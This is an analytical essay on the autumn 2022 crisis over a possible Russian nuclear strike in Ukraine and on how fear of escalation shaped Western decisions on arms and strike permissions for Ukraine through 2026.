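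The 50 percent estimate was conditional, and reports also differ on the condition. In Sanger's account, the CIA warned that the likelihood might reach 50 percent or more if Ukrainian forces destroyed Russia's defensive lines and looked as if they might try to retake Crimea. W. J. Hennigan gives the condition for even odds as a breach of Crimea's defences, in an article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. According to AP, Woodward's condition was that Ukraine surround the 30,000 Russians at Kherson. Ukraine was much closer to doing that than to reaching Crimea, so his version implies a more immediate danger.

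Retellings can easily omit the condition. Woodward, in *Excerpts From 'War'*, describes the assessment as rising from 5 percent to 10 percent and then to "a coin flip". If, to use invented numbers, a Russian collapse had a 20 percent chance, and the risk of nuclear use was 50 percent with a collapse and 2 percent without one, the overall risk would have been about 12 percent, which is still terrifying but far below a coin flip. Sanger adds that nobody knew how to judge the estimate's accuracy because it depended so much on emotion and accident.

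Officials sounded less certain at the time. On 6 October Biden told Democratic donors in New York that the world faced its first direct nuclear threat since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and spoke of "Armageddon". The next day an official told CNN (2022) that Biden had not been relying on new information about Russia's nuclear posture. AP (2022) headlined its report *Biden's 'Armageddon' talk edges beyond bounds of US intel*. Sanger later reported that the remark came straight from the intercepts. Both accounts could be true if "posture" meant where the weapons were, because the United States had not seen any of them move.

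Podvig (2022), in *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat*, also considered the lack of movement important. Writing on 18 October, he thought the world was still several steps from nuclear use. One step would be taking weapons out of storage, which he expected Russia to do visibly. Visible preparation would make sense for a government trying to frighten its opponents, but not for one planning a surprise. American officials told Sciutto they were not sure they would notice Russia preparing one or two small weapons.

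Illia Pavlenko, a former Ukrainian intelligence chief, goes further and says Russia planted the evidence. In the Euromaidan Press article, he describes Russian services identifying Western agents, leaving them free and feeding them documents about a possible strike over the Black Sea. This would explain why there was so much talk and so little preparation. But his chronology is weak, because he says Russia then lowered the threshold in its nuclear doctrine to reinforce the effect, and that change came only two years later. False documents would not by themselves explain the intercepts, though Russia could have staged some of those conversations too.

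*What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn 2026) found that scholars had barely studied the episode. Much of the public evidence comes from American officials who spoke to a few journalists, often anonymously. These officials had seen intelligence that outsiders have not, but they also had an interest in showing that the danger was real and that they had handled it well.

### Warnings to Moscow

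The White House had begun preparing for a Russian nuclear strike months earlier. In May 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set up a team that wrote a playbook of responses to unlikely disasters in the war. That autumn Sullivan worked through scenarios at the Pentagon with Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and General Mark Milley, the senior American military officer. They started with a Russian tactical strike, chose an American response, guessed Russia's next move and continued from there.

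Biden told his advisers that he would not use nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear strike on the battlefield in Ukraine. According to Woodward, his other options ranged from a warning shot that killed nobody to a conventional attack inside Russia. Biden did not commit to any of them in advance.

The Americans publicly promised a severe response without describing it. Sullivan said on 25 September that Washington had privately told the Kremlin, at very high levels, to expect "catastrophic consequences". Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke to Lavrov, and Milley called Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff.

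The best-documented conversation is Austin's call to Shoigu, the Russian defence minister, on 21 October. On Iowa Public Radio (2024), Woodward read from what he called a literal transcript. Austin said that the United States knew Russia was considering using tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and that their use on any scale would be "a world-changing event". According to India TV (2024), he also warned that Washington would reconsider the limits it had set on its own actions in the war, and that China, India, Turkey and Israel would isolate Russia. Shoigu replied that he did not take kindly to being threatened. The Pentagon's public summary of the call mentioned only the importance of keeping lines of communication open.

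The most specific threat is known only second-hand. In May 2024 Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, claimed that the Americans had told Russia they would respond to any nuclear explosion, even one that killed nobody, by destroying all Russian positions in Ukraine with conventional weapons. CSIS also mentions reports that the United States, Britain and France had privately threatened conventional retaliation. Allison finds an American threat of this kind fairly credible because it did not depend on agreement within NATO, but accepts that it may have been a bluff.

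There was good reason to doubt that the United States would carry out its threat. Doing so would have meant an armed clash with Russian forces, which Biden and Sullivan had tried to avoid since the invasion because they believed any such clash could easily lead to a third world war. Even so, Putin could not be sure that they would hold back after a nuclear explosion, and if they did attack, Russia might lose the army it had used the weapon to save.

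### The "dirty bomb" calls

On 23 October, two days after Austin's call, Shoigu telephoned the American, British, French and Turkish defence ministers. He told them that Ukraine might be planning to set off a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Russia claimed that Ukraine would then blame Russia for the attack. Russia also sent a letter to the United Nations, and its defence ministry announced preparations to operate in a radioactive environment.

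The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim in a joint statement that day. American officials feared that Russia was inventing a pretext for its own nuclear strike. According to Woodward's account on PBS, Austin told Shoigu this and added, "Don't do it," and Shoigu answered, "I understand."

Putin said he had personally ordered the calls. The magazine article *Why Vladimir Putin Would Use Nuclear Weapons in Ukraine* (2022) took this as a sign that Russia was preparing a nuclear strike, or something close to one. The fear was reasonable, but Podvig's forecast was better. The same article also describes the calls as an attempt to sow doubt about the facts of the war, which fits later events better. Through the calls, Russia could keep nuclear danger in the news while posing as the country trying to prevent it.

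The campaign lasted less than a week. On 26 October Putin repeated the accusation but said that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. He also denied having raised the subject first, saying "All we did was hint in response to statements made by Western leaders" (quoted in Perkovich 2026, *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*). The warnings of an imminent dirty bomb stopped after 27 October, and on 2 November the Russian Foreign Ministry reaffirmed that nobody could win a nuclear war.

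### Pressure from China and India

Washington also asked countries that Russia might listen to more readily to speak up. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Shoigu on 26 October that nuclear use went against "the basic tenets of humanity". American officials prepared Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, to brief Xi on the intelligence during a visit to Beijing in early November. Xi then publicly opposed using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Woodward writes that Biden also asked Xi directly for help and that Xi agreed to warn Putin, but Sanger considers it unclear what, if anything, Xi conveyed in private.

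China and India had their own reasons to object. Allison points out that both have nuclear-armed rivals and would gain nothing from a lower threshold for nuclear use. They also had influence over Russia, which needed buyers for the oil that Europe was giving up.

The timing only partly supports the idea that China and India changed Russia's behaviour. Singh's call came just before the dirty-bomb warnings stopped, but Putin softened his language on the same day, so the change may already have been under way. Xi made his public statement on 4 November, two days after the Russian Foreign Ministry's, so it cannot have caused the softening, though an earlier private message might have. One official quoted by Sciutto thought that China and India had some effect but admitted, "I can't demonstrate this positively".

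### Why Russia gave up Kherson without a nuclear strike

On 9 November Shoigu ordered the withdrawal from Kherson on television. Two days later Ukrainian soldiers entered the city, which Russia had declared its own six weeks before. Putin had said on 21 September that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory, and after the annexation that threat, taken literally, covered Kherson. Russia instead withdrew its army across the Dnipro and dug in on the other side.

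William Burns, the director of the CIA, met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara on 14 November and delivered one of the bluntest American warnings. Naryshkin apparently thought that Burns had come to negotiate an armistice, and said that Russia would have to keep the land it held. Burns corrected him and described in some form what would happen if Russia used a nuclear weapon. Naryshkin swore that Putin did not intend to use one. The warning may have mattered later, but it cannot explain why Russia left Kherson quietly, because the retreat was already over.

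The retreat helps explain why Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Ukraine never surrounded the 30,000 soldiers or reached Crimea, so none of the reported conditions for the 50 percent estimate were met. Putin preferred losing a city to using a nuclear weapon, but this does not show that he would have accepted losing a whole army.

Specialists disagreed about what a nuclear strike could have achieved on the battlefield. The Association of European Journalists (AEJ) quotes Talmadge's view that Russia's tactical arsenal looked "tailor-made" for breaking up large Ukrainian forces, such as those threatening Kherson. Freedman replied that armies in this war did not concentrate in such large numbers, so a nuclear weapon would have been of little use to Russia. Podvig thought the remaining option was to shock Ukraine into surrender by killing tens of thousands of civilians, which might not have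 worked and would have left Russia isolated.

Russia also had other ways to hurt Ukraine. After its defeat near Kharkiv, it struck power supplies and a dam. *Going Nuclear* quotes Putin calling such attacks "warning strikes". The following month, Russia began a much larger bombing campaign against the electricity grid.

Putin may never have intended to use a nuclear weapon. Minic, the French historian, is sure that he did not, and Putin said in March 2024 that he had not considered it when his forces had to leave Kherson. The absence of any detected preparations supports both claims. Burns, who had access to the intelligence, disagreed. Ukrainska Pravda's *CIA chief urges West not to be frightened by Kremlin's nuclear threats* (2024) reports that he said in September 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk", which he linked to the fighting around Kherson. Both views may be partly right,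 since Putin could have had no plan to use a nuclear weapon in October and still have decided to use one after a disaster.

Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, tested the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons. He had no verifiable evidence from Moscow, but found that each theory helps explain Russia's restraint and that deterrence and the international taboo on nuclear use stand out. The American warnings fit deterrence, but Putin would have had reason to hold back even if he had dismissed them all, because a strike had doubtful military value and his army could retreat. Western threats and Asian objections probably made an already poor option worse, and they would have mattered more if the army had been trapped.

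### What officials learned

Milley described the problem to Sanger as a "nuclear paradox": the better Ukraine did at driving out the Russians, the more likely Putin was to threaten to use a bomb or reach for one. Officials who believed this had to worry about Ukrainian success as well as defeat. In a war game that Sanger watched, Russia split NATO by detonating one nuclear weapon and demanding an end to all military support for Ukraine.

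Burns still thought the risk in 2022 had been real, but he told an audience in September 2024 that the West should not be "unnecessarily intimidated", according to NBC Bay Area. American officials became less worried once the front settled into a stalemate, though they kept refining their plans.

Autumn 2022 also gave analysts a standard for judging later threats. Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion and December 2024. Perkovich dismisses most of them as allusions or gestures, but he makes an exception for late September and early October 2022, when public and secret evidence together indicated that Russian military leaders might be preparing the ground for a strike. He warns that treating every remark as a threat makes people less ready for a serious one.

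*The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) argues that by April 2026 Russia's nuclear signals had lost much of their power over Western policy. That is plausible for speeches and routine exercises. But the American estimate concerned a Russian collapse in the south, and in two of the three reported versions the trigger was Crimea. Officials who took the estimate seriously therefore had a reason to hesitate over weapons that might help Ukraine reach the peninsula.

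## How nuclear risk shaped decisions on arms for Ukraine

Whenever Ukraine asked for a new kind of weapon, its patrons had to compare what the weapon would achieve with the chance that sending it would lead to nuclear war. A simple formula describes the choice. A patron should send the weapon if

V > Δp × C

where V is the value of sending it, C is the cost of a nuclear war, and Δp is the amount by which the delivery raises the probability of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 5 and C is 1,000. The two sides are equal when Δp is 0.5 percent. If the delivery adds 0.3 percent to the risk of nuclear war, the expected loss is 3 and the patron should send the weapon. If it adds 0.7 percent, the expected loss is 7 and the patron should keep it.

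No intelligence agency can tell a risk of 0.3 percent from one of 0.7 percent. Ten arms deliveries without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low, because even if each carried a 0.5 percent risk, all ten would pass safely 95 percent of the time. It would take about 600 safe deliveries to rule out a risk of that size with 95 percent confidence. Officials therefore had to rely on other evidence, such as whether Russia was taking warheads out of storage.

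Russia's threats work by raising a patron's estimate of Δp, the added risk of nuclear war from sending a weapon. They can hardly raise C, the harm such a war would do, because everyone already knew it would be a catastrophe. Raising the estimate of Δp by a few tenths of a percentage point may be enough to make a government hold back a weapon, even if it thinks Russia is probably bluffing.

Refusing to send a weapon also carries risks, and Δp should include them. If giving way convinces Russia that nuclear threats work, it may make more of them, and one of them may escalate. If so, some deliveries add almost nothing to the risk, or even reduce it. V also changes over time, because a weapon that would have been valuable one summer may be much less so a year later, when Russian forces have dug in.

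American officials used a rougher version of this test. Allison reports that they asked whether Ukraine needed a weapon, whether Ukrainians could use it, whether the United States had any to spare, and how Russia would respond. The question about Russia concerns Δp, and the others concern V and what the patron would give up.

### No Western troops and no no-fly zone

The patrons' largest restraint was their refusal to fight. Allison traces it to a Cold War habit that Alexander George, an American political scientist who studied how the superpowers managed crises, called the "basic rule of prudence" in 1988. Neither superpower should start military action against the other's forces, so neither should let a regional ally drag it into a war with the other. In the formula, direct combat would raise Δp far more than any delivery of arms.

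Within days of the invasion, Ukraine asked for a no-fly zone, in which outside air forces would have shot down Russian aircraft over Ukraine. The United States had helped enforce such zones over Iraq, Bosnia and Libya, but none of its opponents there had nuclear weapons. Chesnut (2023), in *US/NATO-Russian Strategic Stability and the War in Ukraine*, quotes NATO's explanation that a zone over Ukraine "would bring NATO forces into direct conflict with Russia". To protect their pilots, NATO countries would probably also have had to attack air defences inside Russia and Belarus.

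Another firm limit, according to Allison, is that NATO countries do not let aircraft take off from their airfields to attack Russian forces. Russia has kept to a matching limit by not openly attacking NATO territory. The American and Russian militaries also set up a communication line soon after the invasion to avoid accidental clashes.

Two incidents tested these arrangements. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Poland. It looked Russian at first but had probably come from Ukraine's air defences. In March 2023 a Russian fighter brought down an American drone over the Black Sea, which Chesnut considers the closest the two countries had come to direct conflict. Neither incident led to retaliation, and no American died in either.

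Governments argued more about sending soldiers in non-combat roles. In autumn 2023 the British defence secretary, Grant Shapps, raised the possibility of training Ukrainians inside Ukraine, and Medvedev replied that Russia would treat the instructors as legal targets. The United States opposed sending even trainers. Victoria Nuland, a former senior State Department official, explained in May 2024 that Putin might attack the trainers' bases and then decide that NATO territory was "fair game".

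In February 2024, Macron said that the West could not rule out sending troops to Ukraine, a remark meant to keep Putin uncertain about what it would do. French officials said that they had in mind jobs such as clearing mines or making weapons. Putin's spokesman warned that Western troops in Ukraine would make war with NATO inevitable. Germany, Britain, Poland and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, soon ended Moscow's uncertainty by saying that they had no plans to send any. A few weeks later Putin sounded calmer, citing Biden's promise not to send American troops as a reason not to expect a collision.

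### The weapons that Ukraine asked for

| Weapon | Ukraine's request | Refusal or delay | Approval | First known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish MiG-29 fighter jets | March 2022 | March 2022 | March 2023 | Spring 2023 |
| HIMARS rocket launchers | Spring 2022 | May 2022, for longer-range rockets | June 2022 | June 2022 |
| Patriot air-defence systems | 2022 | March 2022 | December 2022 | May 2023 |
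| Leopard 2 tanks | Spring 2022 | Until January 2023 | January 2023 | June 2023 |
| Abrams tanks | 2022 | Until January 2023 | January 2023 | February 2024 |
| Storm Shadow cruise missiles | 2022 | No firm public refusal | May 2023 | May 2023 |
| F-16 fighter jets | 2022 | January 2023 | May to August 2023 | August 2024 |
| ATACMS missiles, shorter-range version | 2022 | Until autumn 2023 | September 2023 | October 2023 |
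| ATACMS missiles, 300 km version | 2022 | Until early 2024 | February 2024 | April 2024 |
| Taurus cruise missiles | May 2023 | Since 2023 | None by October 2026 | None |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Autumn 2024 | October 2025 | None by July 2026 | None |

On 8 March 2022 Poland offered to fly all its MiG-29s to Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, for the United States to pass on to Ukraine. According to *For as Long as It Works* (Idarand 2025), an Estonian study of Russia's nuclear signals, Washington rejected the plan because it feared escalation. Ukrainian pilots already flew MiG-29s, so training was not the obstacle. Poland wanted the jets to leave from an American base and Washington did not, which suggests that each preferred the other to run the risk. A year later Poland and Slovakia delivered MiG-29s themselves. Russia said it would destroy the jets but did not attack either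 country.

HIMARS are truck-mounted launchers that can fire several kinds of rocket. Biden said on 30 May 2022 that he would not send rocket systems that could strike into Russia, and then approved HIMARS with rockets that fly about 80 kilometres. Before delivery, Ukraine had to promise to use them only against targets inside its own borders. In December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had also secretly altered the launchers so that they could not fire longer-range missiles. Putin had threatened to hit new targets if Ukraine received such missiles. When the HIMARS arrived, Russia responded mostly by moving its ammunition depots further from the front.

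Patriot batteries shoot down aircraft and missiles, so they posed little threat to Russian territory. In March 2022 American officials said that the system would need American crews, which the ban on sending troops ruled out. In December, after Russia had begun bombing Ukraine's power grid, they agreed to provide it and then trained Ukrainians to operate it. Russian officials warned that the delivery would escalate the war. In May 2023 Russia fired missiles at a Patriot battery in Kyiv and damaged it, but did not retaliate against the countries that had supplied it.

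Scholz did not want Germany to be the first to send modern Western tanks without the United States. The Pentagon objected that the Abrams burned too much fuel and was hard to maintain. On 25 January 2023 Biden promised 31 Abrams anyway, and the same day Germany approved 14 Leopards and allowed other countries to send theirs. Putin's nuclear warning came a week later. Allison finds that Russia's rhetoric focused less on tanks than on missiles that could strike far behind the front.

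Storm Shadow is a British and French cruise missile that flies more than 250 kilometres. In February 2023 Putin warned that the longer the range of Western weapons, "the further we will have to move the threat away from our borders". This added little to the threat Ukraine already faced, because Russia was already trying to take as much of the country as it could. Britain sent the missiles in May, on condition that Ukraine fire them only within its own territory, and France followed in July with its version, SCALP. Ukraine used them against the Russian fleet in Crimea, which moved many of its ships to a port further east.

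In January 2023, Biden said he would not send Ukraine F-16s. Denmark and the Netherlands were willing to give Ukraine theirs but needed American permission, because the United States makes the aircraft. Biden agreed in May to let allies train Ukrainian pilots, and his administration approved the transfers in August. According to Chesnut, the United States again required Ukraine not to use the aircraft against Russian territory. The first jets arrived about a year later. Lavrov had called them "an unacceptable escalation" and later a nuclear threat, but Russia responded militarily by attacking Ukrainian airfields.

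Washington was especially reluctant to send ATACMS, a ballistic missile that HIMARS launchers can fire. Biden seems to have worried that if Ukraine regularly struck Crimea or Russia with American missiles, Russia might treat the strikes as an attack by NATO. Blinken reportedly told a group of experts in early 2023 that a Ukrainian operation to take Crimea would cross a Russian red line. The Pentagon also said it had few ATACMS to spare. The United States sent a version with a range of about 165 kilometres in autumn 2023 and the 300-kilometre version the following spring. Ukraine used the longer-range version against an airfield in Crimea in April 2024, and Russia did not retaliate against the United States.

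In all these cases Russia tried to destroy the weapons or adapt to them, and it kept bombing Ukrainian cities. Its attacks were constant, so it is hard to tell which were retaliation. Western governments have also blamed Russia for sabotage in Europe, including arson and parcel bombs. But Russia did not openly attack a supplier or use a nuclear weapon.

Two of the weapons had not reached Ukraine, including Germany's Taurus, which flies about 500 kilometres. Ukraine wanted it partly to attack the bridge between Crimea and Russia, a project Putin was personally attached to. Scholz argued in February 2024 that German soldiers would have to help with the targeting, which would make Germany a participant in the war. Friedrich Merz supported sending Taurus while campaigning to replace Scholz, but changed his position after becoming chancellor in 2025. *Писториус высказался по поводу поставок дальнобойных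 ракет Taurus на Украину* (Королева, 2026), an article in a Russian state newspaper, reports that he now says Ukraine has long-range weapons of its own. It also mentions Moscow's claim that a delivery would entitle Russia to strike German military sites.

Merz's reason has some merit. If Ukraine can already hit distant targets, a German missile adds less military value (V), while the added nuclear risk (Δp) may be unchanged. But this reason was much weaker in 2023, when Ukraine had few long-range weapons and Germany still refused to send the missile.

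The American Tomahawk missile can fly more than 1,500 kilometres. In July 2025 Trump considered sending Ukraine some of these missiles, which could reach Moscow and St Petersburg, according to Коваленко (2025), in *Трамп розглядав передачу Україні ракет Tomahawk, здатних вразити Москву та Петербург*. He decided against it for the time being after tense talks with Zelensky on 17 October, as Литвин (2025) reported in *Трамп не планує надавати Україні ракети Tomahawk*. Trump mentioned America's own need for the missiles and the danger of escalation. In July 2026 he also put off a decision on sharing the technology, according to a pro-Trump blogger, Sundance (2026), in *President Trump Pauses Consideration of Giving Ukraine Patriot or Tomahawk Missile Systems*. His reason this time was unrelated to Russian nuclear weapons: Ukraine might one day become an enemy and use the technology against the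 United States.

American caution over Tomahawks extended even to a NATO ally. In June 2026 Washington was about to drop a plan for Tomahawks in Germany, partly because officials thought Moscow would consider it escalatory, according to Orlova's *US Set To Scrap Tomahawk Missile Plan For Germany* (2026). A month later, Euronews' *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany, Merz says* (2026) reported Merz's announcement that the United States had approved a sale after all. Germany, which NATO has promised to defend, received an approval that Ukraine had sought without success.

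### Permission to strike inside Russia

For the first two years of the full-scale war, the United States did not allow Ukraine to fire American weapons at targets in Russia. In December 2022 the State Department said it was neither encouraging nor enabling strikes beyond Ukraine's borders. International law allowed such strikes in self-defence, but NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg did not say so explicitly until February 2024. Meanwhile, Ukraine used its own drones against Russia.

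Zelensky had to endorse the ban publicly. In February 2024, while Congress was holding up money for Ukraine, he said that his country had no right to use its partners' weapons outside its occupied territories and would never do so. Allison points out that, as a result, whenever Ukraine shot down a Russian aircraft over Russia, it had to imply that it had used one of its own weapons.

In early May 2024 David Cameron, then the British foreign secretary, suggested that Ukraine could use British weapons inside Russia. Moscow threatened to hit British military targets in Ukraine and elsewhere. But Idarand notes that the Storm Shadow missile contains American components, so Britain could not lift the limit on its use inside Russia without Washington's consent.

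On 10 May 2024 Russian troops crossed the border into the Kharkiv region. The attack made it unusually clear how much the American ban on strikes inside Russia hampered Ukraine's defence, because Russia could gather soldiers and artillery a few kilometres inside its own territory, where the United States did not let Ukraine hit them with American rockets. On 29 May Blinken said that American policy had to adapt to events on the battlefield, and the next day officials confirmed that Biden had made an exception allowing Ukraine to use American weapons against forces across the border that were attacking Kharkiv. Ukraine still could not fire ATACMS into Russia.

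Within days of the Kharkiv exception, Ukraine used HIMARS to destroy air defences just inside Russia. Moscow warned the United States of "fatal consequences", and Putin asked why Russia should not give similar weapons to others who could strike the countries arming Ukraine. Russia prepared to send anti-ship missiles to the Houthis, a Yemeni movement attacking ships in the Red Sea. It dropped the plan after American and Saudi pressure, according to a CNN report cited by Idarand. The plan was the closest Russia came to direct retaliation for the exception, and it would have been an indirect attack with conventional weapons.

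In August 2024 Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region without first telling its Western backers. The backers accepted the use of their armoured vehicles and artillery there, although Britain excluded its Storm Shadow missiles. Putin called his response an "anti-terrorist" operation and did not increase his nuclear threats. Ukraine still wanted to use ATACMS missiles against the airfields from which Russian aircraft took off to drop glide bombs. Zelensky argued that the idea of Russian red lines had "crumbled" and that nobody had a rational reason to deny Ukraine long-range strikes.

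The United States had not yet agreed. On 12 September Putin said that allowing such strikes would put NATO countries "at war with Russia". American officials also argued that most of the Russian aircraft had moved out of ATACMS range, which would have been a reason to refuse even if Russia had no nuclear weapons.

On 17 November 2024, Biden gave Ukraine permission to fire deeper into Russia. *US allows Ukraine to fire deeper into Russia ahead of Kursk battle* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the latest White House reversal on which weapons Ukraine could have and how freely it could use them. Thousands of North Korean soldiers had arrived to fight for Russia, at first in Kursk, so Biden could present the decision as an answer to Russian escalation, which probably made it look less provocative. The American presidential election was also over, and Idarand thinks that giving permission before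 the vote could have badly damaged the Democrats.

Ukraine fired ATACMS into Russia on 19 November and Storm Shadow the next day. Russia responded with its revised nuclear doctrine and the Oreshnik launch, neither of which extended the fighting to a new country. Idarand calls the decision to permit these strikes "too little and too late". The permission covered only targets connected with the battle for Kursk. Airfields and supply depots behind other parts of the front remained off limits, so most of the aircraft that drop glide bombs were as safe as before.

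In May 2025 Ukraine's allies revealed that they had agreed to lift all remaining limits on range, but in practice the Pentagon under Trump kept a veto. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that the Pentagon had been using a review procedure since late spring to block ATACMS strikes on Russia. In November 2025 Ukraine announced that it had again fired ATACMS at targets in Russia.

By late 2026 the argument was mainly about Ukraine's attacks with its own drones and missiles. On 17 November Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a meeting of Ukraine's backers that strikes deep inside Russia had neither slowed its advance nor brought peace closer. Nowakowsky (2026) reports in *Germany, UK push back after US criticizes Ukraine's deep strikes into Russia* that Colby also thought attacks on commercial sites could strengthen Russian support for the war and make the Kremlin more willing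 to escalate. His examples included warehouses of Wildberries, an online retailer that denies Ukraine's accusation that it supplies the Russian army. Colby did support "medium-range" strikes, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

The debate was now mostly about whether the attacks worked, and escalation was only one part of it. American permission also mattered less, because Washington could refuse to let Ukraine fire American missiles but could only try to dissuade it from launching its own drones.

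### Four kinds of limit

George observed that rivals sometimes keep a conflict from growing by limiting the weapons they use, the targets they attack, who takes part or where they fight. These limits are usually unwritten, and each side must infer them from what the other says and does. Allison applies these four kinds of limit to Ukraine, and the table extends his analysis to late 2026.

| Kind of limit | Early in the war | How the patrons loosened it | What remained in late 2026 |
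|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No Western jets and no missiles that could reach far into Russia | They sent jets, cruise missiles and 300 km ballistic missiles | No Taurus or Tomahawk for Ukraine |
| Targets | Caution over Crimea and no Western weapons fired into Russia | They accepted strikes on Crimea, then near Kharkiv and Kursk, and later more widely | American objections to deep strikes |
| Participants | No Western combat troops or official training missions in Ukraine | France discussed support roles | No Western troops openly in combat |
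| Geography | Ground fighting only inside Ukraine, and no attacks from NATO territory | They accepted Ukraine's incursion into Kursk | NATO territory outside the fighting |

Ukraine's backers loosened their limits on weapons and targets the most, and hardly loosened their limit on sending their own troops. They could supply weapons with longer range in steps of a hundred kilometres, and allow strikes across one stretch of border before another. Sending troops in steps that nobody notices is much harder. If Russian fire had killed American or French soldiers, their governments would have been under heavy pressure to respond, and any response might have killed Russians.

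Small quantities also limited what Ukraine could do with the weapons it received. Thirty-one Abrams tanks could not change the course of the war, and the longer-range ATACMS missiles arrived in small numbers. A supplier could therefore approve a type of weapon but send so few that both their military value and the risk of escalation stayed low.

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two radar stations that Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles. Russia's doctrine could be read as allowing a nuclear response to such an attack. American officials complained that the radars had played no part in the war on Ukraine, and stressed that the drones were Ukrainian-made. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to destroy a number of Russia's strategic bombers. Ukraine had a stronger justification for this attack because the bombers had been launching missiles at it. No non-nuclear state had ever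 done such damage to another country's nuclear forces, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

The limits fell more heavily on Ukraine than on Russia. Russia refrained from using nuclear weapons and from openly attacking NATO, but it used nearly every other weapon it had against targets throughout Ukraine. The states arming Ukraine accepted detailed restrictions on its defence, and in return got only Russia's restraint towards themselves.

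American officials loosened the restrictions on arms for Ukraine step by step. After a step drew no Russian response, one official said, the reasoning was "can we do the next thing?" Sergei Markov, a Russian analyst, said that the Americans had decided to cut Russia's red lines "into dozens of small thin red threads" and cross them one by one. Schelling described the same tactic in 1966 as easing across a boundary without giving the enemy a clear occasion for reprisal.

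Whether small steps reduce the total risk depends on how Russia decides whether to escalate. If the risk depends only on the total amount of aid, ten small deliveries are as dangerous as one large delivery of the same total. Small steps are safer if Russia is more likely to react to a sudden change, or if the patron can notice warning signs and stop. Both seem plausible in this war. But small steps also gave Russia time to prepare for each weapon, and a patron that moves slowly enough may lose more in V than it gains by reducing risk.

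### Washington, London, Paris and Berlin

Washington supplied more weapons than any other country, and allies needed its approval for many of theirs, including F-16s and Storm Shadow missiles. Its estimate of the added nuclear risk (Δp) therefore often constrained allies too. Under Biden, it approved weapons late and in small steps. Allison thinks it was too cautious from early 2023 at the latest, but accepts that without records of the decisions, nobody can prove what each threat changed.

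Britain tended to be the first to provide new types of weapons. It promised modern tanks before Germany or the United States did, and sent cruise missiles months before the United States sent ATACMS. But in July 2024 a new British government said that firing Storm Shadow into Russia would be lawful, yet still did not approve deep strikes. Britain was more willing than the United States to accept the nuclear risk, but could not always act on its own judgement.

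France's position on supplying missiles was close to Britain's, but France was more open to sending troops. Macron argued in April 2024 that the West had made a mistake by announcing its limits every day. Critics made a similar argument about Biden's decision before the invasion to rule out sending American troops. But France did not send combat troops either.

Germany gave Ukraine a great deal but was reluctant to act alone. Scholz waited for the United States to promise tanks before he agreed to send German ones, and he never sent Taurus missiles. Germany has no nuclear weapons and relies on the United States to deter an attack on it, which may explain why it kept its policy so close to Washington's. But nuclear status cannot explain the whole pattern. The United States has far more nuclear weapons than Britain or France and was more cautious than either, while Poland and Lithuania have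 none and were often bolder than Germany. Countries near Russia may simply value a Ukrainian success more, which raises V.

In October 2026 Germany promised Ukraine another €1 billion for interceptor drones and long-range weapons but still withheld its own Taurus missile, according to ntv's *Selenskyj lässt bei Wunsch nach deutschen Taurus nicht locker* (2026). A Ukrainian missile paid for by Germany can hit the same depot as a Taurus, but Germany does not have to take part in the targeting, and Russia has a weaker excuse to retaliate against Germany.

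The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, called Colby's criticism of the deep strikes "quite a stupid thing" and said that Russia's attacks on Ukrainian heating and power deserved the criticism instead. His British counterpart, Wes Streeting, had "no doubt" that the strikes had weakened Russia's war effort, according to Euronews' *US criticises Ukraine's 'deep strike' campaign against Russia* (2026). In early December the Russian business outlet RBC reported that Streeting and Colby were still arguing over whether Ukraine's partners should tell it how to fight, which Streeting opposed.

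## How much of the delay was due to nuclear fear

Ukraine's backers usually gave more than one reason for withholding a weapon. Besides the risk of escalation, American officials cited maintenance, small stocks and the time needed for training. Governments also worried about money, voters and splits in the alliance. Any of these could have slowed a delivery even if Russia had no nuclear weapons, so the length of a delay does not show how well Russia's threats worked.

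The reasons for the delay also overlap. Germany wanted the United States to send tanks alongside it for the sake of allied unity, but probably also because it did not want to face Russian retaliation alone. Ukraine was short of F-16 pilots in 2024 partly because nobody had agreed to train them in 2022. An official who fears escalation may prefer to talk about maintenance because it sounds less timid.

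### Cases that separate the causes

The interruption of aid that probably did Ukraine the most damage had little to do with nuclear fear. In October 2023 Biden asked Congress for about $61 billion for Ukraine. Republicans in the House of Representatives held the money up until April 2024, mainly because of a dispute over the Mexican border and doubts about funding the war at all. Ukraine lost the town of Avdiivka in February. In April Christopher Cavoli, the American general commanding NATO's forces in Europe, told Congress that Russia was firing five shells for every Ukrainian one and would soon be firing ten.

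Shells were scarce in Europe too. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but it delivered only about half of them on time because its factories could not make enough. By then few people thought sending shells would provoke a nuclear war, so the shortfall gives some idea of how slow aid could be without that fear.

Trump suspended military aid in March 2025 mainly to compel Ukraine to negotiate. The suspension came three days after a televised quarrel with Zelensky at the White House, and he soon stopped sharing intelligence as well. He resumed both on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Escalation was on his mind, since he had accused Zelensky during the quarrel of gambling with a third world war. But he resumed aid even though Russia had not accepted the ceasefire, which he would have had little reason to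 do if fear of Russia had been the main reason for the pause.

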